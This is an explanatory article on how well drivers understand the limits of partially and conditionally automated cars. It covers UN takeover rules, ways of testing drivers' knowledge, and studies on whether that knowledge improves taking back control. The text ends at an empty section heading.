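# Whether drivers' awareness of an automated vehicle's limits can be verified, and why it matters for taking back control

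## What does a driver have to know when a car can drive itself only some of the time?

A car with conditional automation drives itself on certain roads, up to a certain speed and in suitable weather, and returns control to a person when those conditions end. While the system drives, the person behind the wheel may look away from the road to read, work or watch a film, but must take back control within seconds when the car signals. In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for such a system, which it sold in Germany as Drive Pilot from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

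How safely control passes between car and driver may depend on how well the driver understands the system's limits, meaning the situations it cannot handle. A carmaker can test a car's sensors before selling it, but it is much harder to find out what the buyer believes about those sensors, or whether that belief will help when the buyer looks up from a film at 130 km/h. Asking drivers for more awareness also makes the car less valuable to them, since much of what they pay for is the freedom to stop paying attention.

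### Partial and conditional automation

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere), according to how the person and the system divide the work. Problems with driver awareness arise mainly at Levels 2 and 3, where the system does much of the driving but still depends on a human.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed. The driver still has to watch the road, spot hazards, judge whether the conditions suit the system, and step in at once when it goes wrong. The driver may take both feet off the pedals and, in some cars, both hands off the wheel. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that UN rules now allow hands-free Level 2 driving on motorways as long as the car constantly monitors the driver. The driver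 may not look away for longer than in any other car. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, requires makers to design them so that drivers do not take up activities beyond those that manual driving permits.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions. SAE International calls the person in the driver's seat a "fallback-ready user". This person does not have to watch the road, but must notice a takeover request (the car's signal to resume driving) and respond in time. SAE's standard distinguishes being receptive in this way from monitoring, just as people can notice a fire alarm without keeping watch on it. The user must also react to obvious mechanical trouble even when no request comes. For example, the user is expected to intervene if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but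 is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

The level of automation describes the feature in use, not the whole car. One of the standard's examples is a car with adaptive cruise control, lane centring and a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams. Its owner drives to the motorway, becomes a fallback user in the queue, and is a driver again when the traffic clears. The person's role changes several times on one commute while the seat, the wheel and the view stay the same, which makes it easy to mistake which level is active, an error called mode confusion. The mistake does not change the person's role, so someone who watches a film at Level 2 is still the driver and is being negligent.

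### Operating conditions and limits

A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which it is built. Drive Pilot had narrow operating conditions. In Germany it worked in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later up to 95 km/h, as Auto.cz reports. In the United States it worked only on certain motorway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. A buyer who remembered only that "the car drives itself on the motorway" would have been wrong most of the time.

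A motorway exit, heavy rain or roadworks can each end the conditions in which a car can drive itself. The exit is the simplest case, because the car's map and route show where the permitted road ends. Heavy rain gradually shortens the distance at which sensors can reliably detect an object, and the system may slow the car before handing over control. Roadworks often remove or move lane markings, and even a well-informed driver cannot predict when the car will hand over control. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines gets past a short faded stretch by following its map and the car in front, then issues a takeover request when it reaches a longer one.

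At Level 2, the driver has to keep track of these limits. The United Nations rule for Level 2 allows the system to miss some conditions, so the driver has to notice them. At Level 3, the system itself has to refuse to activate outside its operating conditions and detect when they are about to end.

The SAE definition of Level 3 requires the fallback user to be qualified, able to drive and receptive, but does not mention knowing where the system fails. This comes close to implying that the driver only needs to be able to answer an alarm. There are two reasons the driver might also need to know the system's limits. First, the system can fail silently, as when a sensor misreads the scene and the system does not detect the error. No takeover request follows, and only a driver who had some idea that this could happen has a reason to look up. Second, knowing the limits helps a driver prepare. Someone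 who knows that the system stops at the exit can put the laptop away a minute early. Both reasons are plausible, but neither establishes that knowledgeable drivers in fact take over better, which has to be tested by experiment. The first also raises a problem, because a driver who worries enough about silent failure to keep looking up has gone back to supervising, which is Level 2.

### One handover under Regulation No. 157

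The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, the motorway form of Level 3. It applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or other separation between opposing traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The cap rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes by itself during an emergency stop.

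Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h while its driver reads. The regulation distinguishes two kinds of event that can start a handover. A planned event is one the system knows of in advance, such as reaching the exit. An unplanned event is one that is likely to happen at some point but is unknown beforehand, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance or a load falling off a lorry. For a planned event, the system must issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event.

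The takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and includes a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The car stops any film playing on its own display, but it can't control a book or phone the driver is holding. The system keeps driving during the request and may slow the car. The warning must escalate within four seconds and include a signal the driver can feel.

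The driver can end the automation by using the off switch with a hand on the wheel, by steering, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by taking hold of the wheel and looking at the road. A touch of the brake cancels ordinary cruise control, but here a driver who brakes hard with no hand on the wheel only slows the car and triggers a takeover request. The system stays on and keeps steering. After the handover, the driver gets the whole task back at once. The car does not drop to Level 2, because the regulation forbids an automatic switch to any function that keeps steering or controlling speed, apart from a brief steering aid that fades out.

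If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its own lane, or in a safer place if it can reach one. Its braking should not exceed 4 m/s² except very briefly or after a severe failure. Once stopped, the car stays there until someone moves it manually, and the system will not reactivate until the driver has restarted the engine.

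A car travels 16.7 metres a second at 60 km/h and 36.1 metres a second at 130 km/h. With constant deceleration a, stopping from speed v takes v²/2a metres. At 4 m/s², that is 35 metres from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h.

| Time after the request | If the driver does not respond | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning escalates | 67 m | 144 m |
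| 10 s at the earliest | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 s (from 60 km/h) or 19 s (from 130 km/h) | The car is at a standstill | about 200 m | about 525 m |

These figures are for a car assumed to hold its speed for the full ten seconds and then brake at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, such a car has to issue its request more than half a kilometre before the exit.

The ten seconds is the minimum time the car waits before it stops relying on the driver, and an unplanned hazard may be closer than that. A system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in a little over four seconds. If a fallen load appears at that range, the driver may have less than ten seconds before reaching it, so the system has to handle it without the driver. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a blocked lane, which takes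 about 130 metres at 5 m/s², the braking rate assumed in setting the detection range. Researchers use the term time budget for the time between a takeover request and the moment when the driver must be in control. In an emergency, this can differ from the ten-second wait. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may also start its minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting.

These timings come from the 2023 text, which the UN has since amended. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of proposals, includes four supplements up to June 2025, on matters such as data recording and lane changes. The summaries mention no change to the four-second or ten-second timings. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the responsible UN working party supported another supplement, on safety management, in September 2026.

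### Three meanings of "awareness"

"Awareness" here can mean at least three different things, and a driver can have any one of them without the other two.

Standing knowledge of the limits is what a driver could write down when away from the car, such as that the automation stops at roadworks and does not work in heavy rain. An owner who has studied the manual and would pass any quiz on it still has this knowledge after falling asleep in a motorway queue, but does not know what the car is doing and is in no state to drive it.

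Knowing what the car is doing now means knowing which level of automation is active and whether a takeover request is under way. Someone in a borrowed car may see the automation symbol lit on the dashboard and correctly understand that the car is driving itself. But if they have a laptop on their knees and a coffee in one hand, and nobody has told them that roadworks end the automation, they know nothing else that would help them take back control.

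Readiness to act means being awake, in position and able to take the controls promptly. A driver can be ready in this sense and still wrongly believe that the Level 3 system is on and can handle roadworks, when she actually switched on the Level 2 assistant as the traffic cleared. She sees the cones and could respond in a second, but she waits for a takeover request that may never come.

Psychologists have terms that overlap with these. A mental model is what a driver believes about what the system does, how it works and where it fails. It includes standing knowledge of the limits, but it can be false even when it is detailed and the driver is confident in it. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It covers the traffic as well as the state of the car, so a driver who knows exactly which level is active may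 still have very little situation awareness after reading for twenty minutes.

Trust is the driver's willingness to rely on the system, and it may not match what the driver knows. An owner who knows the rule about heavy rain may still leave the system on in a downpour because it has worked through fifty showers. The United Nations rule for Level 2 warns that the better the system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it always to work, and the less they supervise it. Its introduction also acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the manufacturers' explanations.

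The United Nations regulation for Level 3 requires the car to display its current state and check that the driver is available, meaning present, awake and able to respond. The car checks this using signs such as blinking and head movement. The system switches on only if the driver is belted in and available, the road and weather are suitable, and the self-check and data recorder are working. None of these conditions concerns what the driver knows about the system's limits.

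## How can a driver's understanding of the limits be tested?

A Level 3 car doesn't check what its driver believes, so finding out requires testing the driver. Researchers have tried true/false statements, confidence ratings, interviews about specific situations, photos and videos of road scenes, and records of where drivers switch the system on, but they have not settled on a standard test. *Identifying Outcome Measures to Evaluate Drivers' Knowledge of Vehicle Automation* (Hungund, McDonough and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 120 measures that might reveal a driver's knowledge, including crashes, steering, eye movements and heart rate. The report, written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, uses direct questions about the system as its "gold standard" because the other measures also depend on things like traffic and experience.

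Direct questions can test what drivers know in general about an automated vehicle's limits, but not whether they will know which level of automation is active on the road or be ready to act.

### True/false statements and confidence ratings

In a true/false test, the driver judges statements such as "the system works in heavy rain". This measures whether the driver can recognise a fact when it is stated, but not whether they would think of it on a wet motorway. A driver who guesses every answer will still get about half of them right, so asking how sure the driver is of each answer helps to separate knowledge from guesswork.

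Hi-Drive, a European research project on automated driving, developed a questionnaire of this kind for Level 3. In *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024) gave its 28 items to 211 members of a German test-driver panel in summer 2022. Before answering, 107 of them read SAE International's description of Level 3, and 104 read a plainer one that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute wrote for the public. Participants judged each item and rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

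Twelve of the items have the same correct answer for any Level 3 system. They mostly concern how to operate the system and what the driver may do while it drives. Nearly everyone knew that a driver may not drink more alcohol just because the car is driving. Far fewer knew that the driver has to switch the system on. People did about as well as guessing, or worse, on the statement that the system activates itself as soon as conditions allow. It made no difference which description they had read.

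Nearly everyone also agreed that the system asks the driver to take over if it fails, and Metz and colleagues marked that answer as correct. But the answer is correct only for failures that the system detects. Silent failures, which it does not detect, give drivers the best reason to look up. A respondent who has never heard of them gets the mark, while one who hesitates because she knows that sensors can misread a scene may lose it.

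Most of the other limits appear among another twelve items, which have no right answer because one Level 3 system may manage roadworks or heavy rain while another may not. Metz and colleagues could therefore only record what people expected. Over 90% expected the system to give early warnings and drive in stop-and-go traffic, and 85% expected it to change lanes automatically. Most did not expect it to cope with snow or heavy rain. Opinion was less clear on motorway entries, junctions and roadworks. Metz and colleagues put the share who expected the system to manage them at about 67% in their results but about half in their conclusions. A tester can mark any of these answers right or wrong only by writing the questions for one model of car and revising them whenever the maker changes the software.

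The last four items each described a particular system and asked whether it was Level 3. For the two that were, about 75% of answers were right. For a Level 2 motorway system, only 42% were right, so more than half the respondents took it for Level 3. Someone who makes that mistake on the road will believe they may look away when they are still responsible for driving.

Respondents were more confident, on average, when they were right, which is encouraging, but the average cannot be used to identify which confident individuals are wrong. People who were keen on new technology also tended to be surer of their answers, whether or not they were correct, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.068). They scored better overall too, mainly because of three items about handling, such as whether the system is always available. Metz and colleagues suspect that these people were reasoning from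 their experience with cruise control, which also has to be switched on by hand. If so, they reached the right answers without knowing much about Level 3.

### Interviews and filmed scenes

An interviewer can ask a driver what the car would do in a given situation, and then why the driver thinks so. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* with ten commuters in Iowa who had just driven a Tesla Model S to and from work from Monday to Friday. On the motorway, they used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. All of them had cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, but none had used Autopilot before. They had two training sessions on how to operate it.

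Nine of the ten drivers agreed to an interview afterwards. They answered questions about what the car does on an icy road or when it encounters a stopped vehicle, a cyclist, a roundabout or a red light. The training had not covered these situations and the drivers had not encountered most of them, so their answers show what people work out for themselves from a week of ordinary use.

Eight of the nine said that drivers should not use the system on ice, mainly because the car could not detect the lane markings. That reason is sound but leaves out grip, and a driver who has only this reason might trust the system on thin, clear ice where the markings are visible. All eight would have received full marks on a true/false question, which would not have shown their reasons.

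The drivers did worse on city driving. Only two of the nine knew that the car would not respond to roundabouts, junctions or red lights. Two said they did not know what it would do, one thought it could handle roundabouts and red lights but would ignore junctions, and four believed it could handle all three. After a week at the wheel and two lessons, five of the nine therefore credited the car with abilities it did not have. Salehi and colleagues checked the answers against manuals from 2016 and 2019, so the results apply to an older version of Autopilot, and some of the wrong answers might be right for a later one.

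Interviews are slow, and someone has to interpret each answer. Salehi and colleagues had a second person code the transcripts independently, and the two codings agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.85). Interviews with nine volunteers can reveal which mistakes people make, but not how common those mistakes are. Asking about a limit also reminds the driver of it, so someone who answers well about red lights in an interview may not think of them when approaching one.

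Photos and videos bring a test closer to what a driver sees. The driver looks at a scene, perhaps a lane closing ahead behind a row of cones, and judges whether the system could handle it. This measures whether the driver can recognise a limit by its appearance, which matters more on the road than being able to name it. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) used real photos or videos to illustrate 23 of the 49 statements in a Chinese survey. However, the camera is already pointed at the hazard, and the respondent has time to study it, while a fallback user may be looking at a laptop. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the driver would notice the cones on the road.

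### Watching where drivers switch the system on

Researchers can also observe what drivers do instead of asking them questions. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, draws on seven months of records from 132 cars in Gothenburg with Level 1 and Level 2 systems. The cars logged their speed and position, the time of day and whether the wipers were on. A researcher can tell from such data that a driver used lane centring on a country road in the rain. Novakazi also reports an online survey of about 2,100 drivers in Germany, Spain, China and the United States, who often said they used these systems outside the intended operating conditions.

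The beliefs of the drivers in either study are harder to determine. A driver who leaves the system on in a downpour may not know about the limit, or may know and not care. Experts at a workshop raised the same objection with Hungund and colleagues, and added that knowledge can make behaviour worse, since a driver who understands the monitoring system is better able to fool it. Apparent caution is just as ambiguous, because a driver who never uses the system in snow may live where it doesn't snow. The Gothenburg researchers therefore went on to interview twelve drivers about their reasons.

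Logs of this kind are also much less useful at Level 3, where the system has to refuse to activate outside its operating conditions. A driver who knows none of the limits will leave the same record as one who knows them all, unless the car also logs failed attempts to switch the system on. Novakazi describes a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 16 people tried both Level 2 and Level 3 in a car that they believed was automated but that a hidden human was driving. Many saw no point in having two levels and thought that they had to supervise the car in both. They were wrong about Level 3, though on the side of caution, and the researchers learned this by talking to them.

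Hungund and colleagues tested whether drivers' behaviour can replace questions as a measure of their understanding. They gave 65 drivers either 3 or 13 slides about adaptive cruise control, so that some would know much more than others. The drivers then marked 20 statements true or false, rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high, and drove three routes in a simulator. The routes included situations the system could handle, such as a car parked on the hard shoulder, and others it could not, such as fog, a group of cyclists or a vehicle coming the wrong way. The researchers used a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict each driver's test score from their behaviour.

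The models predicted test scores poorly. One with 395 variables, including personal details, accounted for 18% of the variation in scores. Narrower models did somewhat better. The best one without personal details used drivers' behaviour in situations where they had to take over, and accounted for 19%. Adding details such as age, gender, ethnicity and driving experience raised the best figure to 45%, for a model of how drivers reacted to spoken questions and instructions. Even these figures are uncertain, because the researchers checked each model on a fifth of the sample, which is 13 people at most. The most informative part of drivers' behaviour was where they looked. But a model that improves this much when age and ethnicity are added is relying partly on what group a driver belongs to, which would be a poor basis for deciding whether that particular driver understands the car.

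### What 287 Chinese owners knew

Huang, He and colleagues surveyed owners of Chinese-market cars with advanced Level 2 systems, which can change lanes and respond to traffic signs as well as steer and control speed. They started with 781 responses and kept 287, after removing people who did not own such a car, rushed the survey, failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers. Respondents rated the 49 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The perfect response P was 6 for a true statement and 1 for a false one, and a response R earned more the closer it came:

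score = (100/49) × Σ (5 − |R − P|)/5

Picking ratings at random would give an average score of 50 on this scale. The owners averaged 60.4 overall, with 68.4 on adaptive cruise control, 62.2 on limits, 56.2 on lane centring and 56.0 on the newer functions. Scores on the limits ranged from 15.4 to 92.3, so some owners understood them well and others were mostly wrong about them.

Huang and colleagues then used cluster analysis, which sorts people by the similarity of their scores, to divide the owners into four groups.

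| Group | Owners | Pattern of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 80 (28%) | Low scores on almost everything |
| Medium | 124 (43%) | Middling scores on most topics |
| Strong, except on lane centring | 56 (20%) | Good on cruise control and limits, poor on lane centring |
| Strong on cruise control and lane centring | 27 (9%) | Good on both and on limits, worst of all on newer functions |

The two strong groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but the smaller group scored 16 points higher on lane centring and 12 points lower on the newer functions, such as automatic lane changes. A dealer who saw only the totals would not know which functions to warn each group about.

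An owner could also score well by agreeing with everything. Of the 49 statements, 34 described functions or limits that really existed, so an owner who strongly agreed with all 49 without reading them would score 69 out of 100, nine points above the average owner. Huang, Wang and colleagues tried to correct this flaw in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers’ Mental Model*, using the same 287 responses.

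Signal detection theory measures how well people can tell things apart separately from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of true statements that a person accepts and F the share of false ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is zero for someone who cannot tell true statements from false. Bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is negative for someone who tends to agree.

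These owners could barely tell real features of their car from invented ones. For the newer functions, their average sensitivity was 0.2 and their average bias was −1.1. A person with exactly those values would accept 88% of the functions that exist and 84% of those that do not. For limits, the averages were 0.4 and −0.8, and a person with those values would accept 84% of real limits and 73% of invented ones.

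It is dangerous for a driver to believe in a function that the car lacks, whereas a false belief in a limit is mostly an inconvenience. The owners tended to answer yes in both cases, so part of what looks like optimism about the car may only be a habit of agreeing with statements. Optimism probably plays some part, though, because owners who trusted the system more were also more inclined to say it had a given function. Trust was not associated with how much they knew. Owners of more than a year were no better at identifying the limits than newer owners, and were worse on lane centring. Huang and colleagues suggest that the systems fail too rarely for experience to correct a false belief.

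### What a pass mark can show

If a carmaker requires each buyer to answer at least 16 of 20 true/false questions correctly, a buyer who knows 12 answers and guesses the other 8 has a 64% chance (163/256) of passing. A common correction subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. If the buyer guesses half of the 8 correctly, the average result, this gives 16 − 4 = 12, the number of answers the buyer knows. The correction is accurate only on average, and only if people guess at random when they don't know the answer.

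Short tests are easier to pass by luck. If each question has two possible answers, someone who guesses every answer has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 right. Allowing three attempts, each with new questions, raises the chance of passing at least once to 15.5%. A carmaker can reduce these odds fairly easily by adding questions or possible answers. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, the chance of passing on a single attempt falls to 0.6%. With 10 questions, a pass mark of 8 and four possible answers to each question, it falls to 0.04%.

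A total score can mislead even when nobody guesses, and this is a bigger problem than luck. Two drivers could each score 19 out of 20, one wrong about snow, which she never drives in, and the other wrong about roadworks, which he drives through every morning. The second driver is much more likely to meet the situation he has misunderstood.

A tester could require drivers to know certain limits and ask about each in several ways. A driver who knows nothing about the system's limits at roadworks would have a 1 in 32 chance of guessing all five answers correctly on five independent true/false questions about them. This helps if the tester knows which limits matter on that driver's roads, but not with a silent failure that the manufacturer has not discovered, because nobody can write a question about it.

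A wrong guess and a wrong conviction also count the same in a plain total. But a driver who knows she is unsure whether the car can handle roadworks has a reason to look up at the first cones, leave the system off, or check the manual that evening, while a driver who is certain that it can has no such reason. In the Iowa interviews, the two people who admitted they did not know what the car would do at a red light were probably safer than the five who wrongly believed it would stop.

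The score can take the driver's confidence into account. The driver states a probability q that a statement is true, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if it is true and q² if it is false. For a false statement, the penalty is 0.81 if the driver is 90% sure it is true, 0.25 if the driver is undecided, and 0.01 if the driver is 90% sure it is false. This rule also gives drivers an incentive to report their confidence honestly. If a driver believes that the statement is true with probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Ratings of low, medium or high confidence, with no penalty attached, give no such incentive, and a driver who wanted to seem modest could tick "medium" throughout.

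Drivers' confidence ratings cannot replace questions that test their knowledge. In the AAA Foundation experiment, confidence predicted knowledge better than drivers' other ratings of themselves and the system, but Hungund and colleagues note that other recent studies often found no such link.

### Testing every driver or testing a sample

A test at the dealership covers the buyer but not the buyer's spouse, the next owner or a friend who borrows the car, and it goes out of date with the next software update. A carmaker could instead test a sample of drivers before the car is approved. This would evaluate the car's design by checking whether people with ordinary misconceptions can still use it safely.

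Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, show how such a test might work. They start from ISO 21448, an international safety standard that defines misuse as using a system in a way its maker did not intend. Misuse is foreseeable if the maker could anticipate it from knowledge of the system and its drivers. Patel and colleagues chose two of the possible causes listed in the standard's guidance: false recognition, where the driver misperceives the situation, and misjudgement, where the driver decides on the wrong action.

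They then built a scene that could provoke these errors. On a clear day, the automated car is driving in light traffic on a motorway with two lanes in one direction and no lane markings. It moves into the left lane, overtakes a slower vehicle and moves back. When the system reaches its limit, it issues a takeover request with a sound and a message on the display, and the driver takes over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A driver who overestimates the system may respond late, or may take over but steer too little, so that the car leaves its lane. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre and stops at the side of the road.

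The simulator was a gaming wheel and pedals connected to driving software, and it did not move. Patel and colleagues present it as a demonstration and have not evaluated it, so there is no figure for how many drivers cope. The scene also tests the driver's response, which does not require understanding the system's limits, because someone who has never thought about lane markings can still hear the alarm, press the button and steer. A version with no takeover request would come closer to testing whether drivers know that the system can fail without warning.

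A carmaker that ran such a test would need far more participants than most experiments have. If a share p of all drivers can cope, the chance that all n participants succeed is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 0.05^(1/n). For 20 participants it is 0.86, so even if all 20 succeed, about one driver in seven could still be unable to cope.

| Participants, all of whom cope | 95% lower bound on the share of drivers who can cope |
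| --- | --- |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

If one of 20 participants fails, the lower bound on the success rate drops to 78%. To show a rate of at least 99% despite one failure, a carmaker would need 473 participants. Even 99% is not very demanding, since up to 500 of 50,000 owners could still be unable to cope.

The calculation assumes that participants are a random sample of the people who will use the car, which volunteers seldom are. The AAA Foundation's drivers had an average age of 29 and none was over 65, while 91% of the Chinese owners were men. A perfect result from either group would be weak evidence of how a 70-year-old woman who buys the car would do. Participants in a simulator also expect something to happen, so they will probably be more alert than a commuter on a routine drive. Each result covers only the scene tested, so 299 successes with missing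 lane markings are no evidence of how drivers would do in heavy rain. Finding out whether a particular buyer is among the 1% who might fail would require testing that buyer.

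## Do drivers who understand the limits take back control better?

Testing what drivers know about an automated car is worthwhile only if the knowledge helps them take over. In theory, a driver who knows that the system can't handle roadworks expects trouble when she sees a sign for them, so she looks up from her phone and watches the road. She should then know where the other cars are when she has to act, so she can brake or steer sooner and more safely.

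Any of these steps can fail. She may know about roadworks but not think of them that morning. She may see the cones and assume the car has detected them. Or she may understand at once what is wrong and still steer into the car beside her.

### When cruise control does not brake

The clearest evidence that knowledge helps comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020), an experiment on adaptive cruise control. It tested 78 experienced drivers aged 25 to 65 in a University of Iowa simulator, which had a full Toyota Camry cab surrounded by a 360-degree display. The researchers used a screening questionnaire to divide the drivers into two groups of 39, one with a strong mental model of the system and one with a weak one. Both groups learned how to switch the system on and adjust it, but only the strong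 group received detailed information about how it works and where it fails. In a test before the drive, the strong group got 93% of the answers right and the weak group 66%.

The drivers then met several situations that might exceed the system's limits. In three of them, the cruise control did not respond at all, so the driver had to notice that the car was not slowing down. One or two vehicles were usually in the next lane, which made it harder to swerve.

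| Situation | Response of the cruise control | Which group switched it off more often | Which group switched it off faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadworks | None | No difference | Strong |
| Vehicle ahead, off-centre in the lane | None | No difference | Strong |
| Slow motorcycle ahead | None | Strong | Strong |
| Slow vehicle ahead | Began to slow the car | Strong | No difference |

When the system did not respond, drivers in the weak group also came much closer to the obstacle before switching it off. Collisions were few, but the weak group had more. The researchers think these drivers were slower because they were unsure what the car would do.

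The slow-vehicle result is harder to interpret, because the informed drivers intervened more often even though the car was already slowing. That may have been sensible caution, but a Level 3 driver who takes over whenever the system might be in difficulty loses much of the benefit of automation.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between the drivers, because the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. Those in the strong group may have had more experience with cruise control or been better drivers. Such differences could also explain why drivers with higher test scores switched the system off faster. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety concludes that a modest amount of information was enough to produce large differences in performance, but this design cannot establish that. To test the claim, researchers would have to give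 the information to a randomly chosen half of the drivers.

The result is also hard to apply to Level 3. A driver using cruise control is still steering and is supposed to be watching the road. When she sees a slow motorcycle, she has to work out whether the car will brake for it, and knowing the limits helps her decide. At Level 3, a driver who gets a takeover request knows she has to take over, whether or not she understands the system's limits. If the system fails without a request, a driver who is reading doesn't see the motorcycle, so she doesn't consider whether the car will brake. Knowing the limits could still make her look up in time, but an experiment with drivers who are already watching the road provides little evidence of whether it would.

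*J3016* classes adaptive cruise control on its own as Level 1, two levels below the systems in question, so findings about it may not apply to them. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British review of 59 studies, warns policymakers against relying too heavily even on existing Level 2 research when they consider newer driver-assistance systems. The review also found that drivers had a limited understanding of where driver-assistance systems work.

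### Feeling aware and being slower

*Mental models and driver takeover in automated vehicles* (Nasser, Morrison and Wiggins, 2025) reviewed 38 peer-reviewed studies of how drivers' mental models relate to their return to manual control. The review found three themes, which were drivers' understanding of the system, how they direct their attention, and their attitudes towards the system. These themes fit the proposed chain quite well. But a thematic analysis groups the topics that researchers have studied and does not estimate how much faster or safer an informed driver is, so the review does not show that all 38 studies found a benefit from knowledge.

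*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), an article for Macquarie University in Australia, quotes Nasser as saying that a driver's mental model "determines their ability to take control". He thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to take a course when they buy a car, and would prefer displays that continuously show the system's status and limits.

The Macquarie group's later experiment, which Downes also describes, supports that view less than it may seem to. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. When the car was driving itself, they rated their own situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true of both hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

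The researchers take the gap between how aware drivers felt and how they performed as a sign that the drivers' mental models were wrong. But the experiment compared automated with manual driving, and a driver with an accurate mental model might also have reacted late because she had nothing to do. To find out whether knowing the car's limits reduces the delay, the researchers would have to compare informed and uninformed drivers in the same automated car. The experiment does give a reason not to measure awareness by asking drivers how aware they feel, since those in the automated condition felt more aware and did worse.

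### Better knowledge without better driving

Researchers in France, one of them at Renault, measured knowledge and driving in the same people. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023), 40 volunteers drove a simulated Level 2 car in three weekly sessions. They began with a tutorial on four situations in which some of the automation could switch itself off: sharp bends, traffic jams, fog and erased lane markings.

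One group had a basic dashboard that showed which systems were on. The other group's dashboard also had a cloud symbol that grew and turned from yellow to red as the system approached a limit, with a message about the cause and what to do. This group heard sounds and felt vibrations in the steering wheel when control returned to them. In the first and last sessions, each driver met 20 situations in half an hour: bends, traffic jams, foggy areas and stretches without markings. The automation could not handle four of them, one of each kind.

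After both of these drives, participants rated their agreement with statements about the system, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely right). The group with the cloud display averaged 6.2 on whether the automation could handle any bend, and the other group averaged 4.3. The cloud display group averaged 3.8 on whether the cruise control could brake to match the speed of any vehicle ahead, and the other group averaged 2.0. Both groups were more wrong than right about braking, even after a tutorial that covered traffic jams.

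Drivers who had the cloud display did not drive measurably better in bends or traffic jams, the two situations they understood better. They did drive better in fog, although they knew no more about it than the other group. After the automation switched off in fog, they stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the other group.

Practice had similarly mixed effects. The table counts an improvement as "yes" if it was statistically significant on at least one measure.

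| Situation | Display improved knowledge | Display improved driving | Practice improved knowledge | Practice improved driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp bends | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic jams | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fog | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erased markings | No | No | No | Yes |

Drivers' knowledge and driving improved together only once, when they practised on bends, which suggests that better knowledge does not reliably produce better driving. Where the lane markings were erased, drivers stayed closer to the centre of the lane by the last session (1.07 metres away, down from 1.42), although their answers about that situation had not improved.

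These results are weaker evidence against the value of knowledge than the table suggests. With about 20 people in each group, the studies could easily have missed a real improvement, so "no" doesn't mean there was no effect. The gains in knowledge are also doubtful. The display produced a significant difference on only two of 12 questions (p = 0.029 and p = 0.032), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing 12 questions. If the drivers learned very little, we wouldn't expect them to drive better. There is stronger statistical evidence for the improvement in fog (p = 0.007), but the display was warning drivers at the time as well as teaching them. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers may have noticed the cloud in their peripheral vision and reacted without learning anything from it.

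The display also affected trust. Between the first and last sessions, the median change in trust on a ten-point scale was an increase of one point in the group with the cloud display and zero in the other group. The drivers who saw more about the system's limits came to trust it more, not less, perhaps because they expected it to warn them. At Level 3, a driver with that kind of trust would be less likely to notice a silent failure.

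### Seeing the hazard and still crashing

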